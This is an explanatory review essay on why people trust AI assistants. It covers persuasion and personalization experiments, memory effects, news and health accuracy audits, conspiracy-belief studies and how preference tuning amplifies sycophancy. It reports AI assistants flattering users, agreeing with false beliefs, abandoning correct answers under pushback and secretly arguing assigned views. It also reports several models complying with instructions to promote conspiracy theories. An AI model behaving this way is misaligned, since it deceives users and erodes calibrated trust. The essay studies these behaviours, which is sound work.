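The original article reported this difference as statistically significant. In September 2026 the researchers corrected a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026, *Author Correction*). The corrected estimate is 48.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so tailoring might have helped a great deal or not at all. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* cites the 81.2% as evidence that chatbots can adapt their arguments to individuals, but that figure can't show how much the adapting contributed.

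Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues provide a much more precise estimate in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about political issues. The researchers tried three ways of personalizing the models, including adding the person's opinion and reasons to the prompt and training models on conversations that came with personal data.

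| | Salvi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 900 | 76,977 |
| Personal information | Six demographic and political details | Opinion on the issue and reasons for it, plus nine other details in some versions |
| Effect of AI without tailoring | Odds of agreement 21.9% higher than with a human opponent (not significant) | Opinion moved 8.5 points out of 100 |
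| Added by tailoring | Odds 48.7% higher (not significant) | 0.43 points |
| 95% confidence interval for tailoring | −2.9% to +127.6% | 0.22 to 0.64 points |

In the larger study, tailoring increased the AI's effect by only about 5%, and no tailoring method added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with simply telling it to be persuasive. The two studies use different scales, but their results don't conflict, because the first study is too imprecise to rule out a small effect from tailoring.

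*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, an earlier experiment on written messages, found no benefit from tailoring. But in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts note that they tested only one model and one way of prompting it, and say they expect other experiments to find an advantage.

Even a chatbot with no stored information can adapt during a conversation. If a participant objects to a tax because she runs a small shop, the chatbot can address that concern in its next reply. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. Adaptation may explain some of that gain, though the conversations also had room for more facts. The experiments therefore measure what a profile adds to a conversation, which may be less than the overall effect of personalization.

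A familiar assistant does not necessarily have more influence either. After the four weeks of ordinary use, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed some participants' assistants to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Over eight weeks this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open argument with a separate chatbot in a survey.

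The main reason was that the subject seldom came up, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, it would average about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 ÷ 0.60), still far below the effect of the open argument. The experiment did not vary personalization, so it can't show whether a more personal assistant would have done better.

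### When memory makes a model agree

Memory can also make an assistant's replies more sycophantic. Jain and colleagues collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 American students, about 90 questions per student. They gave five models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, sometimes adding a student's chats or a short memory profile drawn from those chats. Another model checked whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the poster.

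| Model | Change in excessive agreement with a memory profile |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | +16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | No significant change |

Knowledge of the user explains only part of the increase in agreeableness. Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 9%, when given invented conversations unrelated to any participant. A long chat of any kind may lead some models to agree more.

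The students also compared political explanations that models had written with and without the students' chat histories. The explanations written with the histories leaned further toward a student's views only when the model could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%.

The way a company stores past chats also seems to matter. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that five models, tested with three memory systems, agreed with users' mistaken beliefs more often when they used a memory system than when they had the chat history itself. Much of the increase came from the step that extracts memories. One plausible reason is that a short note loses context. If a man complains about his sister after an argument and apologizes for it a few lines later, the full chat contains both remarks, but a memory might record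 only that his sister treats him badly.

All five models in Jain and colleagues' test date from 2025, and GPT 5.1, the newest, showed no significant change, so memory does not inevitably make a model agree more with its users. Greater agreement could weaken calibrated trust, because users may take an answer that reflects their own opinions as a sign that the assistant understands them. Why models learn to agree in the first place has more to do with training than with memory.

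### Confiding in a company

People tell chatbots about debts, illnesses and failing marriages. This is good evidence of trust only if they have thought about how they could suffer if the information got out. Some may confide in a chatbot because it is available in the middle of the night, or because it won't gossip or look shocked. They are trusting that nobody they know will find out, which is different from trusting the company that runs it.

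The DeepMind trial suggests that people may not notice how much they disclose. Akbulut and colleagues counted the pieces of personal information in participants' messages. The number rose over the five days in every group, and rose faster when the chatbot had a memory. Yet people in the memory group did not describe their conversations as any more intimate than others did. Participants averaged 3.34 disclosures with personalization and 3.04 without, a small difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

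Participants did not report more regret about sharing information with a personalized chatbot than with a non-personalized one, or find it creepier. By the end of the trial, people in all groups were more willing to say it was acceptable to tell an AI intimate things. Nothing bad had happened to their information, though, so these answers show how people feel before a breach of trust.

Disclosure also raises the cost of such a breach. A simple way to express this is:

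expected harm = chance of misuse × harm if it happens

Suppose a woman thinks an AI company is half as likely as a social media company to misuse her data, but she tells its assistant things that would do four times as much damage if misused. Her expected harm from the AI company is then twice as high (0.5 × 4 = 2), even though she is right to trust it more. A hacker, a court order or a family member who picks up her phone could also expose her chats. The company could use them to choose advertisements or make its recommendations more convincing.

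Awareness of an AI's influence may not be enough to protect people from it. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, the investors who heard tailored arguments knew that the AI had influenced them more, but they still changed their rankings more often.

The strongest argument for memory is that some answers are worse without personal information. A doctor who forgot a patient's allergies between visits would be dangerous, and an assistant that doesn't know a user's allergies could be too. That is a reason to store allergies, but not to store every complaint a user makes about a spouse. Akbulut and colleagues recommend making it easy for users to find and remove what they have shared.

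People may rarely delete their exchanges with an assistant, even when it is easy. Participants in Jain and colleagues' study could delete any exchange they didn't want the researchers to use. Only six of the 38 did, and they removed 14 of roughly 3,400 questions. Participants may have had little to hide, or may have asked their most private questions somewhere else.

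## Are assistants trusted because they are more accurate?

People may trust assistants simply because their answers are usually useful. If someone asks ChatGPT how to get red wine out of a shirt and the advice works, that is a better reason to trust it than its friendly tone.

Accuracy could explain why some people trust assistants more than feeds, but only if assistants are more accurate and users can tell. Recent tests suggest that assistants answer most ordinary questions correctly. However, people often cannot tell when an answer is wrong, and the accuracy of feeds is hard to measure in a comparable way.

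### News and false claims

The best-known audit of assistants' news answers, now more than a year old, is the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU's) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The EBU and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found a significant problem in 45% of answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

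The 45% includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. Missing or misleading attributions were a serious problem in 31% of answers, and major inaccuracies, such as invented details or outdated facts, appeared in 20%. These results were somewhat better than those of an earlier BBC study. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures.

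NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, tests chatbots more often. It asks them about provably false claims in the news and counts how often they repeat those claims. The rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that during that year chatbots had begun searching the web and refusing fewer prompts. Both changes made them more useful for some questions, but answering more prompts also gave them more chances to repeat falsehoods.

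NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026, down from 35% in an earlier round. The January round used only ten claims, so the fall may partly reflect which claims NewsGuard picked.

Chatbots did better in a newer test. In mid-July 2026, NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR put 30 questions to the six most popular chatbots in the United States. The questions concerned 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran, such as the claim that Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). They left a falsehood unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries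 above the search results did so more often than the ordinary links.

NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it challenged the falsehood at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI's answer to a question about Ukrainian soldiers in France did not meet this standard because it presented a made-up magazine report as real and raised doubts only in its sixth paragraph.

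A Google spokesperson reasonably objected that such queries are "rare". Audits like these use questions that chatbots are likely to get wrong, so the results are weak evidence of how often chatbots are wrong about everyday topics such as wine stains. But chatbots also make mistakes on topics other than foreign propaganda. In August, several models gave Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, misinformation about false claims circulating online, even after the charity had published corrections.

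Questions about how to vote are closer to everyday use. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes NPR's report on a study of seven AI products in October 2026, just before the US midterm elections. The study found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as by causing them to miss a deadline. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. If the differences between assistants are real, a good experience with one is a poor reason to trust another.

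### Health

Researchers led by Penn State found that chatbots answered everyday health questions with nearly 76% accuracy. They presented the study in June 2026, but the models they tested were already old: ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama3-8b (Yesil, 2026, *Large Language Models Fail One in Four Medical Queries*).

In an audit published in *BMJ Open*, researchers rated 49.6% of 250 answers from five chatbots as problematic, including 30% they considered only somewhat problematic, according to Daily Sabah's *Popular AI chatbots often give problematic health advice* (2026). They tested free versions in February 2025, with questions worded to push the chatbots toward misleading advice. The New Daily (2026) notes that neutral wording would probably produce fewer errors, but CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* (2026) reports that the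 questions resembled ones people commonly ask.

Chatbots can do very well on general questions. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, they scored higher than a group of experts for accuracy and completeness on common questions about weight-loss surgery, and gave fewer misleading answers. The researchers chose questions they expected chatbots to get right, which makes the test easy but also a fair guide to what many patients want to know.

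People can use an accurate chatbot and still reach the wrong answer. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study, 1,298 adults in Britain decided what to do in medical scenarios, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. According to The New Daily, the chatbots alone got the right medical answer almost 95% of the time, but people using them did so less than 35% of the time.

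Chatbots give bad medical advice partly because users leave out details. In OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), the researcher Andrew Bean describes a chatbot that told a person with a life-threatening condition to take aspirin and stay home. That person had left out an explicit description that another user had included. OPB also describes a study in which chatbots treated 52% of emergency cases as less serious than they were.

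Assistants can also pass on marketing. Researchers asked six chatbots common questions about Alzheimer's disease, autism and cerebral palsy. The chatbots directed users to potentially misleading information from private medical providers, according to Simon Fraser University's *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots and 'concerning' health advice* (2026). A feed might show an advertisement from the same providers, but the user could see who was selling the treatment.

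### Are feeds less accurate?

None of these audits compares assistants with feeds, though NPR compared assistants with search engines. All 15 false stories in NPR's test had also spread on social media, where people could have seen them without a correction. But the researchers chose the stories because they were false, so the test can't show what share of posts in a feed are false.

Other evidence about feeds is indirect. Mosleh and colleagues' results suggest that engagement ranking tends to promote lower-quality news. Exposure to fake news also varies so much between people that an average for "social media" would describe few actual feeds. Nir Grinberg and colleagues found that 1% of the Twitter users they studied during the 2016 US election accounted for 80% of exposures to fake news sources.

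It is also unclear what to count. A birthday photo is neither true nor false, whereas a chatbot's answer may contain a dozen factual claims. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone scrolls past 400 posts a day, of which 1% are false, and asks an assistant five questions, of which 14% get a wrong answer:

false posts per day = 400 × 0.01 = 4

wrong answers per day = 5 × 0.14 = 0.7

The feed is much more accurate per item than the assistant but exposes the user to more falsehoods. The assistant's wrong answers could still do more damage, because the user asked the questions and may be about to act on the answers.

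A fairer test would randomly assign people to answer the same practical questions using either TikTok or an assistant, then score their final answers. I would expect people using assistants to do better on most subjects, but the British medical study is a reason not to assume this from the models' own scores.

### What a conversation does to false beliefs

Accurate information matters more if it changes what people believe. In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand found that talking with an AI model substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts* (2026), they repeated the experiment and tried to find out why the conversations had this effect.

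Participants described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and explained why. A model restated the theory in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. After discussing the theory with an AI that argued against it, they rated their confidence again. The first of two experiments, with 1,290 Americans and GPT-4, varied the conversation.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
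|---|---|
| Original method | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of trying to persuade | 11.6 |
| AI gives replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants see the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI tries to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly differed from the original, though the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about six or seven points. In the second experiment, which used GPT-5.2, belief fell by 14.6 points, compared with 1.4 points among people who discussed something unrelated. A single message tailored to the person's reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, so most of the effect did not require a conversation.

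Combining three experiments, Costello and colleagues found that the AI lowered belief by 10.7 points even among people whose trust in AI was one standard deviation below average. Higher trust increased the effect only modestly. This is good evidence that content matters, because if people were mainly deferring to a machine they trusted, the AI should have had little effect on those who distrusted it.

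AI can also reduce belief in conspiracy theories while the facts are still coming in. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments run within days of the July 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the September 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Conversations with AI lowered conspiracy beliefs by about seven points compared with an unrelated chat, and were more effective than a static list of known facts. Evidence of lasting effects was mixed. People who had discussed the attack on Trump were less suspicious about a second attempt two months later, but discussing Kirk's death had no significant effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

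An AI can also use the same method to spread falsehoods. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people about a conspiracy theory they were unsure of and told the model to argue for or against it. Standard GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued in favour and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against. When told to use only accurate arguments, the model raised belief by 4.6 points and lowered it by 11.0.

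People therefore respond to claims that look factual, and the developer has a lot of influence over whether those claims are true. When the researchers told newer models to promote conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, and belief in them fell by 14 points.

### When people feel more certain

The experiments show that an AI can make people doubt a false belief when researchers instruct it to. But when the Collective Intelligence Project asked people about their ordinary use of AI, 44.5% said they felt more certain about their beliefs after using it, and 4.8% said they felt less certain. The project also reports that AI is a third as likely as social media to cause doubt.

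Greater certainty can mean learning or reinforcement. Suppose one person is 70% sure that antibiotics don't cure colds, reads an assistant's explanation of viruses and becomes 95% sure. Another is 70% sure that they do, asks a leading question, gets an agreeable answer and also becomes 95% sure. Both would report greater certainty in the survey, although the first has learned something and the second has become more confident in a false belief.

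Of the people who reported a change, about 90% became more certain (44.5 ÷ 49.3). If assistants only strengthened true beliefs and weakened false ones, about 90% of those beliefs must have been true. That is plausible for cooking or grammar, but less so for politics or medicine. The survey did not check whether the beliefs were true, and people may misjudge how their certainty changed. The figures are a reason to worry about reinforcement, but they do not show how common it is.

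Social media feeds may cause more doubt than assistants because they expose people to good objections, or because they are full of confidently stated nonsense that makes everything seem uncertain. Less doubt is an improvement only in the second case.

### Shared facts or private realities?

Some people expect assistants to bring users closer to expert opinion because a handful of companies train their models on much the same text and have reasons to avoid embarrassing errors. By this reasoning, two people with opposite politics who ask whether vaccines cause autism should get roughly the same answer. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues describe the hope that AI could restore a shared factual foundation and the fear that bad actors will use it to mislead people on a large scale.

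Others expect assistants to give each user a private version of reality, since nobody else sees a chatbot's replies. The Collective Intelligence Project argues that an AI can reinforce a false belief without saying anything false, just by being consistently agreeable. Jain and colleagues found that some models lean toward a student's politics once they can infer them, which supports this concern.

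The evidence so far favours convergence on factual questions that reliable sources have covered well. Most chatbots rejected most of the false stories in NPR's test, and the effects of the conversations about Trump and Kirk did not differ reliably between Republicans and Democrats. Assistants might even improve feeds. In the study by Costello and colleagues, the proportion of participants who said they would share a post supporting a conspiracy theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after an AI argued against the theory. But these were mock posts that nobody published.

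Assistants are less likely to converge on expert opinion where reliable sources are scarce. NPR cites research by Morgan Wack, who found that AI tools are wrong more often when questionable sources outnumber good ones. On private matters, such as whether a user's sister treats him unfairly, there is no expert opinion, and the assistant usually has only his side of the story.

People could also get different pictures of reality depending on the language they use. In one audit, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time in English and 33% in Mandarin. The differences between GPT-5.2 and its rivals suggest that the choice of company could matter too. Even if everyone used the same assistant, they would all get its mistakes along with its facts.

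To settle the dispute, researchers could have people with opposing views ask their own assistants the same questions, in their own words, for several months. If convergence is the stronger effect, the answers should be similar and the participants' beliefs should move toward the best available evidence.

### Do users check, and do errors reduce their trust?

For trust to be calibrated, users have to find out about mistakes, either by checking or by suffering the consequences.

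The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 countries and territories how often they click through to the original news story. Of all respondents, 4% said they always or often do so from a chatbot, compared with 19% from search and 17% from social media. But only 9% of respondents get news from chatbots, so about 44% of those users say they always or often click through (4 ÷ 9), or between 37% and 53% allowing for rounding.

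For social media, the equivalent figure would be about 31% (17 ÷ 54) if its news audience in those 27 markets was as large as in the full survey, so chatbot users probably click through at least as often as social media users. But chatbot users are unusually keen on news, and all these figures are self-reported. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click on links.

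Among people who click through to a source, 51% of chatbot users and 60% of social media users do so because they want more detail, so not every click is an attempt to verify the story. Chatbot users are more interested in verifying it, which is a good sign for calibration. But a link helps only if it supports the answer. NPR reports that about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the cited sources. Most of these claims lacked a citation, and a small fraction were fabricated.

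Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert interviewed by NPR, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again. He finds the second answer is usually better.

There is less evidence about how people behave after an assistant gives them a bad answer. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review published in 2026, found that most studies of people seeking health information graded chatbots' answers or asked users about their views and habits, and few observed what people did. In the earlier experiment with small cash stakes, trust fell when people learned that an answer was wrong, whether it came from ChatGPT or Google.

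Trust in AI can rise after it makes false claims if people don't learn that the claims are false. In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation promoting a conspiracy theory and by 0.37 after one debunking it. The paper is inconsistent about whether this pattern held across all four experiments, but either way, participants did not trust AI less after hearing false claims from it.

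People who already trusted AI more changed their minds more, whichever side it argued. Frequent users changed their minds less in both directions, perhaps because they had learned some caution from experience, or perhaps because stubborn people use AI more.

Trust probably matches accuracy best on tasks where mistakes show up quickly, such as removing a stain or fixing a spreadsheet. A voter who gets the wrong registration deadline may not find out until the real one has passed, and someone with a mistaken belief about vaccines may never find out. Good results on easy tasks can lead people to trust an assistant on subjects where they don't know how often it is wrong.

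## Why do assistants flatter, and why do people trust flattery?

Suppose a man tells an assistant that he skipped his sister's wedding to watch a football match, and asks whether she is overreacting. He will probably prefer an answer that takes his side to one that suggests he apologize. If the people who help train the assistant share that preference, later versions will take his side more often.

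Preference tuning can produce sycophancy, though sycophancy has other causes. In experiments, people trust an agreeable assistant more than a critical one, but it is less certain that they trust it more than a neutral one. Some users find flattery irritating or suspicious.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

In preference tuning, a second model learns from raters' choices to give each answer a score, or reward. The standard choice model links the rewards of two answers, r_A and r_B, to the chance that a rater picks A:

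P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−t))

If the rewards are equal, the chance is 50%, and it rises toward 100% as A's lead grows. Suppose raters choose between a flattering answer and a plain one, and pick the flattering one 55% of the time. Its lead in reward is then:

ln(0.55 ÷ 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Training adjusts the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. The ideal result of that trade-off is:

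tuned probability of an answer ∝ original probability × exp(r ÷ β)

Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.20 ÷ 0.1), or about 7.4. An assistant that flattered users half the time before training would do so 88% of the time afterward.

| β | Flattering answers after tuning, if 50% before | Flattering answers after tuning, if 10% before |
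|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% |

The raters' preference is 55% in every row. With β = 1, the assistant that started at 50% ends up matching it. With a smaller β, training pushes that assistant far above 55%.

The calculation assumes that the two answers differ only in flattery, that the second model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, and that training reaches the ideal trade-off. In practice, training stops short of that trade-off, and answers also differ in accuracy and clarity. Raters who notice that a flattering answer is false may strongly prefer the plain one.

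*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that light tuning makes a model agree more with users' false beliefs if answers that agree earn a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. A rare but strong dislike of agreement can therefore outweigh a common, slight preference for it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine pairings out of ten. In the tenth, the agreeing answer is absurd and they pick it only 5% of the time. Its average lead is:

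0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × (−2.94) ≈ −0.11

Light tuning would then make the assistant correct the user more often, even though raters leaned toward agreement in most pairings.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often rewards favour agreement in practice. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, then had a model write 64 answers to each prompt that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Publicly available reward models scored the answers. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of prompts.

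Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates led to more sycophancy on those prompts and less on the others. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model to correct mistakes as well as to endorse them. Overall, though, a model was more sycophantic after this kind of tuning than before it.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy will be worse when users rate the answers to their own questions, though they did not test this. Companies create that situation whenever they tune a model on users' thumbs-up clicks.

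Hiring more raters may not solve the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may share a bias that comes from those conditions. Checking whether the raters agree with one another would not remove that bias.

### Causes other than preference tuning

Some sycophancy is present before preference tuning. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from ones that had only learned to continue text to finished assistants. It asked them multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B".

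Even models trained only to continue text shifted toward the claimed answer, and they shifted further when the claim came from a professor than when it came from a stranger who was usually wrong. That is partly sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect that the professor's claim did.

Assistants began to back down from objections later in training. When the researchers responded to a correct answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the earliest versions mostly kept their answers. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the answers in which they had low confidence, and between 6% and 52% of those in which they had the most confidence.

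The models already backed down in this way after training on sample conversations, before preference tuning. Preference tuning then made backing down more common in one model family and less common in another. Yao and colleagues mainly tested small models that answered with a single letter, so larger assistants that reason before answering may behave differently.

Finished assistants also held their answers more firmly, which can make them look less sycophantic than they are. The user's claim may influence a firm model as much as before without changing its answer. The same firmness can stop a user from correcting a wrong answer.

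A model's sycophancy can also depend on how people access it. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports a test of four models, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the same 1,000 prompts in their consumer and developer interfaces. The level of sycophancy differed between the two. Researchers often use the developer interface, so their results may not match what ordinary users see.

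### Do assistants take the user's side more than people do?

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared 11 language models with human judgements. They measured how often each model endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

| What the user described | Number of prompts | Endorsed by humans | Endorsed by models, on average |
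|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | "48% more than humans" |
| Conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Potentially harmful actions, such as lying or forging a signature | 6,560 | No rate given | 47% |

The researchers summarize these results by saying that AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47 percentage points. It can't be a relative increase for the Reddit posts, because the human rate there was zero.

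The models endorsed 51% of the writers of the Reddit posts, but choosing at random would have endorsed about half, because the models had to pick one of two verdicts, according to Cheng, Lee and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title. The result does show that models often missed a fault that people had recognized. But users wouldn't normally get a one-word verdict, and a longer reply might have raised the other person's point of view.

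The other two rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action. For the typical model, that left 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice, or about 29%. According to the preprint, models also endorsed actions much more often than people did under other ways of counting.

Reddit users may not be typical judges of family quarrels either, but the results were similar with judgements from paid online workers.

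### What flattery does to trust

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, people imagined being in a conflict in which Reddit users had blamed them, and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with the supportive AI, on scales that run up to 7.

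| Outcome | First imagined conflict experiment (804 people) | Second imagined conflict experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Moral trust | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

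In the live chat, people who talked to the supportive AI reported 8% more performance trust, 9% more moral trust and a 13% higher likelihood of returning. They were also 10% less willing to apologize, try to improve the situation or change their behavior. After supportive replies, about half of the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict included an apology or admission of fault, compared with three-quarters after critical replies.

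The live chat is the most realistic of the three, and it affected people's judgement the least. Participants may already have had firm opinions about conflicts from their own lives.

The gains in trust are modest, close to the half-point gain from a moderately warm manner in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment and far smaller than the gain from making a very incompetent chatbot moderately competent. But flattery affected moral trust as well as performance trust, so it is especially relevant to personal advice.

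In the second experiment, the researchers told some people that a human had written the reply. This raised moral trust by 1.09 points and performance trust by 0.56, but it didn't change how much the reply affected people's views of the conflict. People can therefore be wary of AI and still let it persuade them that they did nothing wrong.

These experiments have no neutral comparison. For the live chat in their 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the supportive AI to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the critical AI to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable. People may have trusted the supportive AI because it flattered them, or distrusted the critical one because it condemned them. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval.

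The live chat also can't show that the supportive AI was wrong, because nobody knew who was to blame. Someone who had quarrelled with a controlling parent, for example, may have had nothing to apologize for. The evidence that flattery misleads people is stronger for the imagined conflicts, because other people had agreed that the writer was at fault.

### Do people like flattery, or just dislike criticism?

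Two later projects included assistants that neither flattered nor condemned the user. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one, which presented several points of view without taking sides. Both had the same instructions about tone, so they differed mostly in how much they agreed with the user.

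In one experiment, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two assistants. Those who talked to the sycophantic one felt more understood, more validated and more certain about what to do next, but they did not find it significantly more informative. So people like flattery for its own sake, at least compared with a neutral reply.

The longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants. Three groups talked about personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging assistant, and a fourth group used no assistant.

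By the end, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, and felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives. The gap in their inclination to seek advice was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral assistant.

People in the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people in the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). If satisfaction were normally distributed, a randomly chosen person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group about 56% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in how much time they spent with other people.

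A difference this small could still matter if it grew with use, but there is little sign of that over three weeks. Feeling understood by the assistant was the only reaction that increased from session to session, and it also increased in the neutral group. People's moods after each conversation stayed level or declined slightly. People may use a real assistant for much longer than three weeks, so the long-term effect is still unknown.

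Ibrahim and colleagues also ran an experiment on conflicts, with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral one. This suggests that the critical AI caused some of the effects on people's judgement that Cheng and colleagues found, though the two teams did not measure exactly the same things.

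In the last experiment, 500 people tried all three kinds of assistant, without labels, and chose one to keep talking to. The sycophantic assistant was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. These people were more likely to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. Many people therefore seem to choose flattery because it is pleasant, without thinking the advice is better.

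### When accuracy lowers trust

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured trust directly and compared it with how a model behaves when users push back. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions as a baseline, then with three sets of instructions: to put accuracy first ("objective"), to be gently agreeable ("soft") or to agree almost regardless of the facts ("hard").

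| Version | Correct answers after repeated pressure | Accepted the user's framing | Told both sides of the same conflict that they were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 20.3% | 19.4% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 50.5% | 24.6% |
| Soft | 44.7% | 58.8% | 40.7% |
| Hard | 8.7% | 71.6% | 62.7% |

All four versions scored between 53% and 54.3% on a general knowledge test in which nobody challenged their answers. The instructions therefore changed how easily the model backed down, but not its general knowledge.

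Two hundred people then discussed three policies, such as a four-day working week, with one version each. They rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 out of 5, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying. Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these measures.

Extra flattery brought no detectable gain in approval, perhaps because the baseline model already often agreed with users. On three sets of questions where a neutral model would match the user's opinion half the time, the baseline model matched it 72% to 80% of the time. People may be used to assistants that agree with them, and may notice mainly when one doesn't.

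The experiment can't show that people prefer wrong answers, because accuracy was measured on factual questions, while participants discussed policies on which reasonable people disagree. The objective version may also have sounded colder, since the instructions changed both its manner and how readily it disagreed. A more tactful version might have kept more of people's trust.

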